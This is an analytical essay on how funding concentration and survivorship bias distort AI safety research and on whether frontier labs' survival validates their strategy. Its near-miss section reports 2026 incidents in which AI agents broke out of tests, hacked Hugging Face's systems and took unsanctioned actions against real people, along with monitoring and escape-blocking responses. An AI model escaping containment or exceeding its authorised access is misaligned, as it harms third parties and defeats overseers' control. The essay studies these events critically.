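Most AI safety nonprofits sell little or nothing, so they stay open only while donors consider their work promising. Donors therefore influence what the field believes as well as what it can afford. Suppose a large funder likes one approach and doubts another. It pays several groups to pursue the first, and they hire people, publish papers and train newcomers. Groups that prefer the second close or never start. A few years later, anyone who asks which approach is more promising, including the funder planning its next round of grants, finds plenty of work on the first and almost nothing on the second.

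A business that investors misjudge may still win over customers, but AI safety has no similar check on its funders' judgment. Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the field gets only limited feedback on which strategies work. People instead judge strategies by their visible output, which depends on funding.

### How an early belief can outlast the evidence

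A hypothetical funder makes 100 grants per round, 80 for an approach it favors and 20 for one it neglects. The neglected approach is better, with 60% of its grants producing a useful result compared with 40% for the favored one. After one round, the favored approach still has 32 useful results and the neglected one has 12.

The funder might divide the next 100 grants in proportion to the latest results. Or it might give the leading approach more than its proportional share, for example by dividing the grants in proportion to the square of the results. The table shows the favored approach's share of the grants in each case.

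| Round | In proportion to results | Leaning towards the front-runner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 64% | 96% |
| 4 | 54% | over 99% |
| 5 | 44% | almost 100% |

A funder that allocates money in proportion to results corrects its mistake, but the better approach doesn't get most of the money until the fifth round, which is eight years in if each round lasts two years. A funder that leans towards the front-runner drives out the better approach. Under this second rule, the better approach would have won if the favored one had started with fewer than about 69 of the 100 grants. Someone who surveyed the surviving approaches would mostly learn what the funder believed at the start.

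If the two approaches were equally good, funding them in proportion to their results would keep the split at 80 to 20 indefinitely. The favored approach would have four times as many results, even though its work was no better.

The funder could avoid this by dividing each approach's results by its number of grants, which would reveal the 40% and 60% success rates after one round. Outsiders usually can't calculate these rates because they see the results without a full list of the grants. Even the funder can't calculate a rate for an approach it never funded, or for a group that closed before its plan could be tested, as the Center for AI Policy did. For groups that get money, an early grant works much like the luck fixed at entry in the model by Denrell and colleagues.

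A funder may be a good judge, in which case the groups it keeps alive will tend to have good ideas and their survival is evidence of merit. But that evidence comes from the funder's judgement, so the survival of ten groups with the same donor is closer to one favorable opinion than to ten.

### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving supplies most of the field's philanthropic money. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an online digest from mid-2026, lists estimates of what eleven funders gave to AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving's $400 million is about 72% of the $554 million total. The next largest are Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, with $60 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $35 million. The list counts some money twice because some funders give through others. It also leaves out government funding and the frontier companies' spending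 on their own safety teams.

Coefficient Giving reports slightly less for 2025, perhaps because it counts a narrower range of work. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025.

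Coefficient Giving's share of funding may fall even as its spending grows. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates for 2026 total about $1.8 billion, and $1 billion from Coefficient Giving would be about 56% of that. Longview could give $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could give $250 million after giving nothing in this area in 2025. However, there are fewer independent sources of money than there are funders, because some donors support more than one. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, also helps fund a newer grantmaker, Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn funds both Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

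To move faster, Coefficient Giving now requires only one person besides the main investigator to actively approve a typical grant. This leaves decisions to the staff who know the most about a project, but it also means that two people can decide whether a group exists.

Past work also helps attract new money. Coefficient Giving praises Redwood Research, an existing grantee, for pioneering agendas such as AI control, and Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Comparing Redwood's record with that of a group that never had a large donor would partly mean comparing their funding.

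### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the field briefly had a second very large funder. The FTX Future Fund, funded mainly by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched that February and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). About $20 million of this went to 76 AI projects.

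FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that it would probably not pay the grants it had promised. Korbinian Kettnaker had just begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, and his promised grant of $158,000 had not arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money, and he left the next day, although nobody had found fault with his research.

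FTX's support for AI went beyond the Future Fund. *How FTX’s Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organizations. Anthropic received $500 million of this, which left roughly $30 million for all the others.

Grantees who had already received their money could still lose it, because American bankruptcy law can require people to return payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy. FTX's administrators collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits of all kinds without going to court, according to *FTX Examiner Report*. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helps university groups with administration, was among those that returned all their FTX money. The deadline for claims against other grantees was November 2024. One project could therefore keep its grant while an equally good one lost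 it, because the first was paid in July and the second in October.

In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, invited stranded grantees to apply and said it would judge them by its usual standard. It also gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers. These offers probably saved some good work, but a project that only the Future Fund had believed in now had to convince the largest remaining funder.

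Open Philanthropy paused most new grants in the area in November 2022, and later raised its standard because other funding had disappeared and there were more applicants. It estimated that only about 55% of its comparable spending over the previous eighteen months would have met the new standard, but stressed that the rest had not been bad grants. A group could therefore lose its funding even if its work had not gotten worse. No one seems to have published how many of the Future Fund's 262 projects survived.

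### How well experts can judge a proposal

Concentrated funding would be less worrying if experts could reliably recognize good research in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether they can, although its aim was to test whether AI models can judge safety research. Baig et al. used an AI model to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience.

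Four researchers read the proposals for each question and gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Before discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, little more than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68%, but only for judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident.

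Baig and colleagues then kept only clear-cut pairs of proposals, where one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They also let no proposal appear more than ten times. These criteria left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers agree with the preferred choice in 77% of them. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

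The 77% measures agreement, not accuracy, because the "correct" answer is one researcher's opinion. It is possible to work out what it implies about accuracy under a simple assumption. Suppose each researcher picks the truly better proposal with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

*q* is about 87% with 77% agreement and about 62% with 53% agreement. Researchers who trained in similar places probably share some mistakes, so they are probably less accurate than their agreement suggests.

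Even moderate noise adds up when a funder has many proposals and little money. Suppose it compares eight proposals in a knockout contest with three rounds. The best proposal has to win all three, which happens about two times in three if it has an 87% chance of winning each round, but only about one time in four if that chance is 62%. A random draw would pick it one time in eight. The 62% figure may be closer to the truth for the last few places in a budget, where proposals are hard to tell apart. The winner can then publish results while the losers can't, so by the next funding round a near-tie looks like a large difference in merit.

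Real funders have some advantages over the researchers in this experiment. They know the applicants and can ask questions, and real applications may vary more in quality than proposals by one AI model. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. But more time would not remove every disagreement. According to Baig and colleagues, 17% of disagreements came from a misreading by one researcher, while 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Another 21% arose because researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently.

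*InsightPro* (2026) found a similar level of agreement among three experts who scored 72 AI-generated research ideas from 12 domains. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57. If scores follow a bell curve, this means two experts would agree on which of two ideas is better about 69% of the time. They agreed least on whether an idea was sound.

Having several funders would limit the damage from such errors. If each funder wrongly rejects 40% of good proposals and their errors are independent, three funders would all reject only about 6% of the good proposals. More weak proposals would also get funded, so having several funders is better when losing a good idea does more harm than funding a few bad ones.

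### What became of twenty-three grants

Funders could learn how good their judgement is by checking what happened to their grants. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021), an outsider, checked grants made by the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals and new projects. He covered the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, leaving out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

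| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. If the six grants with unknown outcomes all did too, the figure would be 74%. Those six received more money than any other category. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, so he apparently didn't count every grant that met expectations as a success.

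Sempere relied mostly on quick online searches. At first he took finding nothing as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find. Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do better. Experience may predict success, but experienced people probably also leave more traces online.

Sempere's two published examples show how he judged success. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, did better than expected because his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere acknowledged that it was unclear whether the videos produced researchers or donors. A community centre in Moscow did as well as expected because it stayed open and became financially independent.

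Sempere kept the other individual assessments private, partly because publicly calling a grant a failure could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. As a result, readers know how many grants disappointed but not which ideas they funded.

Manifund, which lets individuals decide where to give some of its money, reviewed both its successful grants and its poorer fits in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. One success was ChinaTalk, a publication on China and AI whose newsletter grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers after its first grant. Coefficient Giving's 2026 update lists several successful grantees and its total spending, but not how many past grants achieved little.

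Few grants begin with a numerical forecast that a reviewer could check later. In a discussion of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, someone from the fund guessed that its managers made explicit estimates for 5–20% of grants.

### Why long shots need a count of the misses

Many funders in this field accept a high failure rate because they hope a few great successes will make up for the failures. Sempere mentions this strategy, known as hits-based giving, when he suggests that the fund's disappointing success rate might mean it was taking the right amount of risk.

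That could be true, but the successes alone can't show it. Suppose each grant costs $1 million and a hit is worth $60 million. A funder with one hit in 50 grants gains $10 million, while a funder with one hit in 100 loses $40 million. Both can tell the same story about their hit. A funder also needs to say in advance what hit rate it expects. Otherwise it can explain a low rate as boldness and a high rate as good judgement, and no result would count against it.

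Even a full count of hits and failures takes a long time to become informative. If each grant has a 2% chance of being a hit, 50 grants will produce no hits 36% of the time. If the chance is only 1%, the figure is 61%. A funder with 50 failures therefore can't easily tell a worthwhile strategy from a poor one, and one early hit could make either look excellent. Funders with similar strategies would learn faster by combining their records.

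### Whether the field selects for easy problems

Funding can distort the field even when funders judge each group's results correctly. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued this in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, even if someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check on it. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other and soon has modest results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

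Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem that is likely to matter for humanity's survival. But results are easier to see than importance, so people like Bob come to fill the field. This can happen very quickly. If 80% of people on easy problems and 10% of people on hard ones have enough results to win each renewal, a field that starts evenly split will have over 98% of its people on easy problems after two renewals, regardless of how valuable the problems are.

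He adds that the head of an AI company has a reason to prefer safety experts whose views are compatible with racing ahead. He also believes that newcomers instinctively turn away from a hard problem when they see no way to begin, then justify the choice afterward. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a community largely separate from the existing field.

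The main reply is that working on tractable problems is often the right choice. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay argued that much of what he criticizes is sensible prioritization, and that he got facts wrong about newcomers' technical background. The reviewer also cited researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people still do good work. Another reviewer found Wentworth's account of selection insightful but thought that researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

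These replies weaken Wentworth's verdict on current research more than they weaken his account of selection. He concedes that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones, in which case the field would look just as it does now. The disagreements in *TASTE* suggest that experts can't easily tell by inspection whether the easy problems are the right ones, since they often differed over how to weigh importance against tractability.

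There is less evidence that selection has been as strong as Wentworth believes. In the count of 48 agendas from 2023, the theoretical ones did not clearly disappear faster than the others, though theory is only a rough stand-in for what he means by hard problems. Funders also sometimes pay for ambitious work before it has produced anything. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for rigorous alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Wentworth's argument concerns renewals more than first grants, so a better test will be whether funders renew these grants if the groups have little to show when their money runs out.

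## What the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic shows about building AI in order to make it safe

A safety nonprofit lasts as long as donors believe in it. OpenAI and Anthropic escaped that dependence by selling products and raising money from investors. Both say they build advanced AI partly to make it safer, and both are now among the leading AI companies. That makes them the field's most visible survivors, but their success alone doesn't show that the strategy works.

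### The case for building frontier models

OpenAI gave an early version of the argument in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence what artificial general intelligence (AGI) does to society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

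Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest argument about research. Many of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, so it may be impossible to study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers to fit written principles. Researchers also need to know whether methods that work today will still work on bigger models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them can produce convincing evidence of it.

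These are reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models. The reasons for owning a frontier company have more to do with its effect on other companies, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to compete for staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in it.

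A frontier company can also influence governments. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. Politicians can't easily dismiss such a request as coming from people who don't understand the technology or have nothing to lose by slowing it down.

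Supporters of this strategy admit that it can speed up AI development. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had to avoid speeding up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. Amodei says a leading company has more power to make others improve, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The strongest argument for the strategy is that several companies will build powerful AI anyway, and the world is safer if one of the leaders is careful, even counting the harm it does by competing.

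### What customers and investors can judge

In 2015 it was far from obvious that people who feared advanced AI could raise billions of dollars to build it, or recruit enough good engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can do both. Anthropic's growth is also evidence against the idea that any company that spends seriously on safety will fail commercially.

The survival of OpenAI and Anthropic is not evidence that the risk of catastrophe went down, because customers pay for useful models and investors pay for a share of future profits. A company could have the same revenue whether it raised the risk of extinction by five percentage points or lowered it by five.

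Some safety research also improves the product, which makes the two kinds of success especially easy to confuse. Anthropic acknowledges the long argument over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback was "really" safety research, given its economic value, and says that it was. Later safety methods built on it, and models that follow instructions better can help with alignment research. But customers would have wanted such models even if the method did nothing about the dangers the field fears most, so their willingness to pay can't settle the argument.

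### Other ventures with a safety rationale

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the ventures whose founders planned to build advanced AI themselves and gave safety as a reason. The table lists the best-known ones. xAI may not belong on the list, since many safety researchers never accepted Elon Musk's argument that a truth-seeking AI would be safe.

| Venture | Safety rationale | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
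| Singularity Institute (2000) | Soon aimed to make self-improving AI friendly | Never built it; now, as MIRI, campaigns for a halt |
| DeepMind (2010) | Co-founder Shane Legg already saw AI as a grave risk | Google bought it in 2014; talks about more independence failed in 2021 |
| OpenAI (2015) | Founders feared leaving the technology to Google | Began as a nonprofit; added a for-profit arm in 2019 and restructured it in 2025 |
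| Anthropic (2021) | Former OpenAI staff wanted safety to have more weight | Makes some of the most capable models |
| Conjecture (2022) | Products would help pay for alignment research | Left its early interpretability work; published nothing relevant in 2025 |
| xAI (2023) | Musk said a truth-seeking AI would be safer | Became part of SpaceX in 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Promised to build nothing else first, to avoid commercial pressure | Raised billions; one of its three founders left for Meta in 2025 |

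Four of the seven went on to train frontier models, but these seven are the ventures that people remember. If ten others tried to raise money on the same grounds and failed unnoticed, the true figure is four in seventeen. Denrell's argument about risky practices implies that an expensive bet on ever larger models would look good among the survivors whatever its average result.

The table is more useful as a record of how purposes change. DeepMind and xAI ended up inside much larger companies, and OpenAI gave investors a claim on its profits because donations couldn't pay for the computing power it wanted. Nolan wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Training frontier models costs so much that a venture founded for safety soon acquires owners with other priorities. It may keep its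 original aims, but its survival is no evidence that it has.

### Safety teams that companies disbanded

A company can survive after losing the team that did its safety work. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about priorities, and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

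In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, had decided to leave because he wanted to publish more freely and thought he could be more useful working independently. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready, and that the world wasn't either. A third group, the Mission Alignment team, had only six or seven members and lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. OpenAI described its end as routine reorganization. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to generative AI products.

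These cases differ a lot. Leike left in protest, Brundage left partly because of what he wanted to do next, and Meta's team worked mostly on present-day harms. Moving safety staff into product teams may help if it puts them closer to important decisions. But it also removes a group that could object together and whose disappearance outsiders would notice.

Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI, and other members of his team followed. Their work is now part of Anthropic's alignment research, so the failure of their safety team at OpenAI makes Anthropic look like better evidence that safety teams do well inside companies.

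### Crediting safety with a commercial success

The organization theorists Barbara Levitt and James March described a common way of drawing the wrong lesson from success, which they called superstitious learning, in their 1988 review *Organizational Learning*. People feel strongly that they have learned from experience, but "the connections between actions and outcomes are misspecified". This happens easily in an organization that always succeeds, because it attributes its success to whatever it happens to be doing. It comes to treat its early habits as doctrine, even if it adopted them more or less by chance.

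A boom makes it easy for companies to learn the wrong lesson from their success. Suppose demand for AI is so strong that nine in ten companies grow quickly, whether they are careful or reckless. Any given company will then probably grow and credit its own approach, whether that was caution or speed. The growth is real, but the company has learned nothing from it about the effect of its safety practices.

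Amodei writes that Anthropic has made many mistakes but that "our track record validates the overall strategy". His evidence is that the company often gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If it did, that is a good reason to think its leaders are sincere, but it is a poor measure of risk, because a company can make a large sacrifice that has little effect on anyone's safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, also doubts that the record is so consistent, and says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at its own expense and sometimes doesn't.

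Rival companies can learn superstitiously too. Mowshowitz likes having recruits explain why they chose Anthropic, but points out that candidates who want to fit in there have a reason to praise its safety practices even if they chose it for other reasons. A rival may then copy a safety practice because it overestimates how many people the practice attracts. That would still be a gain for safety, but the rival could drop the practice once it learned that salaries mattered more.

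### Agents that escaped without a catastrophe

Near-misses are harder to learn from than plain successes, as Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Their participants, who included students and NASA staff, judged a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped some checks, including the investigation of a possible design flaw. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings: the mission went well; the flaw caused a problem after launch and the craft survived only because of where the sun happened to be; or the craft was lost.

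Participants evidently treated the near-miss as a success. They rated the manager about as highly after it as after the clean success, and much lower after the loss. The decisions were equally bad in all three versions, and the near-miss had exposed the flaw.

In a second experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Everyone received the same estimate of the danger. Those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on. They didn't dispute the estimate, but the danger felt smaller to them.

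The AI industry had several near-misses in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, and OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's vigilance therefore can't explain why the damage that week was small. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models it was testing had taken unsanctioned actions against real people outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for the worst case. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious.

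An escape that causes no harm is some evidence that escapes are less dangerous than people feared. But it is also evidence that escapes are more common than people thought, and this can easily matter more. Suppose a company expects one escape every two years and thinks it equally likely that an escape has a 1% or a 20% chance of causing severe harm. It should then expect about 0.05 severe accidents a year.

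Three escapes follow, all harmless. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the 20% view falls from 50% to about 35%, and the average chance of harm per escape falls from 10.5% to 7.6%. But if the company now expects two escapes a year, it should expect 0.15 severe accidents a year, nearly three times as many as before. Someone who remembers only that nothing terrible happened will lower their estimate of yearly accidents when they should raise it.

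Even this calculation assumes that the next agents will be no more capable than the last. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, though the Hugging Face incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt. He worries that within six to twelve months, such a group of agents could be able to take over the entire internet. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators similarly describes the attack as a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

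The companies reacted less complacently than the rover experiment would suggest. Nolan reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI added monitoring meant to alert its safety staff within 30 minutes and to stop the activity if they can't resolve the problem in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test and has moved about 150 product engineers to security since April.

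Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin may explain the difference. They found that a near-miss makes people more careful if they see it as a disaster that almost happened, and less careful if they see it as a disaster they avoided. Amodei and the investigators described the 2026 incidents as disasters that almost happened. That view may not last, particularly if several more incidents end harmlessly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

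Outsiders can learn from near-misses only if companies disclose them. Benton wants stricter reporting rules. Without them, a company that looks hard for problems and publishes what it finds will seem less safe than one that doesn't look.

### The dispute over where safety researchers should work

In April 2026 an essay on a forum popular with safety researchers argued that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. Its author believed that two years earlier Anthropic was probably the largest employer of such talent but didn't have a majority. The author didn't consider this concentration clearly bad, since people who want a careful company to lead should presumably work there. The danger is that if Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or if money and status distort its judgement, most of the people best able to notice would be its employees.

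Some readers thought this claim was exaggerated. There are plenty of other safety organizations, and one commenter thought the claim was false for policy, public opinion and forecasting but fairly plausible for technical work. Nobody has published a measure of skill that would settle the disagreement.

Citations at least measure how much attention research gets. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. It classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this research than any of the universities. For generative AI research as a whole, after dividing credit among institutions, the companies had 1,527 papers averaging about 78 citations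 each, and the universities had 3,578 averaging about 22.

This does not prove that research goes better inside a frontier company. Strauss and colleagues chose institutions that had already made significant contributions, so their sample leaves out companies that tried and failed. A paper about a famous model also attracts citations because the model is famous. If the best researchers have moved to the companies, the companies' research will look better even if the same people would have done equally good work elsewhere.

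Attention may also draw the field towards the subjects that companies prefer. Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly focuses on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. Universities did little better, at 6%, so the companies' incentives can't be the whole explanation.

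In October, Bengio made the case for leaving frontier companies. He told researchers there that their safety work was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the aim of releasing the next model. He gave his own career as an example of motivated reasoning, saying that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue research he loved. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, on the "almost resignation" of colleagues who accept that the race will happen and concentrate on making their own part of it safe.

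One reply is that less careful people would replace those who leave. Benton, who did leave, says many of his former colleagues feel trapped by this thought. The strength of this argument depends on the job. A company can probably replace one of many engineers who train models, but it may struggle to replace someone whose objections can delay a release. Bengio also has a stake in this, because he is recruiting for LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. LawZero has no record of reducing catastrophic risk either, so people can't choose between it and Anthropic based on results.

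On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the delay, which was meant to improve alignment and the model's security. The passage calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

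Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The model predicts a much larger effect from a less conspicuous measure. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. If it did this throughout the period of fastest progress, the model predicts that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of most white-collar work about four weeks later.

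These estimates come from one model, made by people who favor a much longer slowdown, and they are very uncertain. They still illustrate why a company's sacrifices are a bad guide to its effect on risk. Anthropic says the six-week delay was costly, but it may have given the world less than half a week of extra time. The main benefit could come from what Anthropic does with the time, or from its rivals delaying too.

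### Whether the case depends on survival

A defender of the frontier strategy can accept nearly all of this. The argument in Anthropic's documents has always rested on mechanisms such as access, imitation and influence, which people can examine one at a time, and on things the company has visibly done, rather than on the idea that the company must be right because it is rich.

The strategy of building AI in order to make it safe depends partly on survival, because a bankrupt company can't push its rivals to raise their safety standards. But commercial success isn't enough. The strategy also depends on the mechanisms through which a lab is supposed to make AI safer, and the evidence for them is uneven.

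Access to frontier models clearly helps with some research, but it is less clear that safety-minded people have to own the company that trains them. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened its safety practices to permanent outside scrutiny in September 2026. Amodei described the arrangement as "employee-like access" and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. If it works, outsiders can do much of the research that once seemed to require owning a frontier company. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a less safety-minded company would never have volunteered to go first.

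There is better evidence for imitation, and rivals do seem to copy safety practices. In its 2023 document, Anthropic promised to publish commitments not to develop models beyond certain capabilities unless it could meet safety standards. It published them that September. OpenAI released a comparable framework in December, and Google DeepMind did in May 2024. In November 2026, two months after Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, OpenAI announced its own agreements with four outside groups.

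It is uncertain how much of this Anthropic caused, because governments were also asking for safety frameworks at the time, including around the summits in Britain and South Korea. The later frameworks were also less strict in important respects, and Anthropic has since dropped its own pledge to halt development, a change that other companies can copy just as easily.

Mowshowitz objects that a company which races in order to set an example encourages others to race as well as to follow the example. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best current practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less powerfully. So the case for having a careful company near the frontier doesn't by itself justify having that company in the lead.

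The right measure, which Amodei proposes, is how the risk from AI compares with what it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. Nobody can observe the risk without Anthropic, but a made-up example shows how the comparison works. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without Anthropic would be 20%, Anthropic's good example lowers it by two percentage points, and each year of lost preparation time adds three points. Anthropic then reduces the risk if it has brought dangerous AI forward by less than eight months, and increases it if by more.

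Reasonable estimates of the acceleration could be higher or lower than eight months. In favour of a higher estimate, Anthropic notes that members of its founding team worked out the scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data, and led the work on GPT-3 while they were at OpenAI. This work predates Anthropic, but any judgement of the wider strategy should include it. In favour of a lower estimate, Anthropic had a version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the boom began anyway, so holding Claude back may have delayed the boom by a few months or not at all.

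The defence has therefore not been refuted, but there is only some direct evidence that other companies imitate a careful one, and very little evidence about the net effect on risk. Anthropic's growth adds almost no support, and its collapse would not have refuted the defence, because a careful company could go bankrupt for reasons unrelated to whether its example made others safer.

### The failure that nobody could study

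When a charity closes, a researcher can track down its former directors, and when agents break into a company, they leave logs. But if the frontier strategy ended in human extinction, no one would be left to study the failure. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. If humanity would be alive and well in 2026 under both kinds of scenario, its survival so far doesn't show which one is true. Useful evidence has to come from something on which they differ, such as whether models that behave well under observation also do so when they believe nobody is watching.

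Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom took this thought further in a 2010 paper on what they called the anthropic shadow (the name has nothing to do with the company). People can only observe a history that left observers alive, so they may underestimate how often the worst disasters happen. If a kind of disaster strikes half of all planets like Earth and leaves observers on only a tenth of those it strikes, only about 9% of the planets that still have observers will have such a disaster in their past. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The main criticism is that our existence is itself evidence, since it is more likely if such disasters are rare. Counting that evidence cancels the supposed bias, so people can estimate the risk from the historical record in the ordinary way. Philosophers still disagree about whether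 people may treat their own existence as evidence like any other.

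## How a visible failure can discredit a sound approach

People who don't see failures tend to overrate whatever survived. They can also make the opposite error of dropping a good approach after a bad start and never finding out that it was good. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) called this the hot stove effect. The name refers to a cat that burned itself on a hot stove and, according to Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, would never jump on even a cold one.

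### Why a bad first result lasts

The first results of any research agenda depend partly on luck. A group with bad luck underrates the agenda and stops, so it never gets the later results that would correct its opinion. A group with good luck overrates the agenda but carries on, and its later results bring its opinion back towards the truth.

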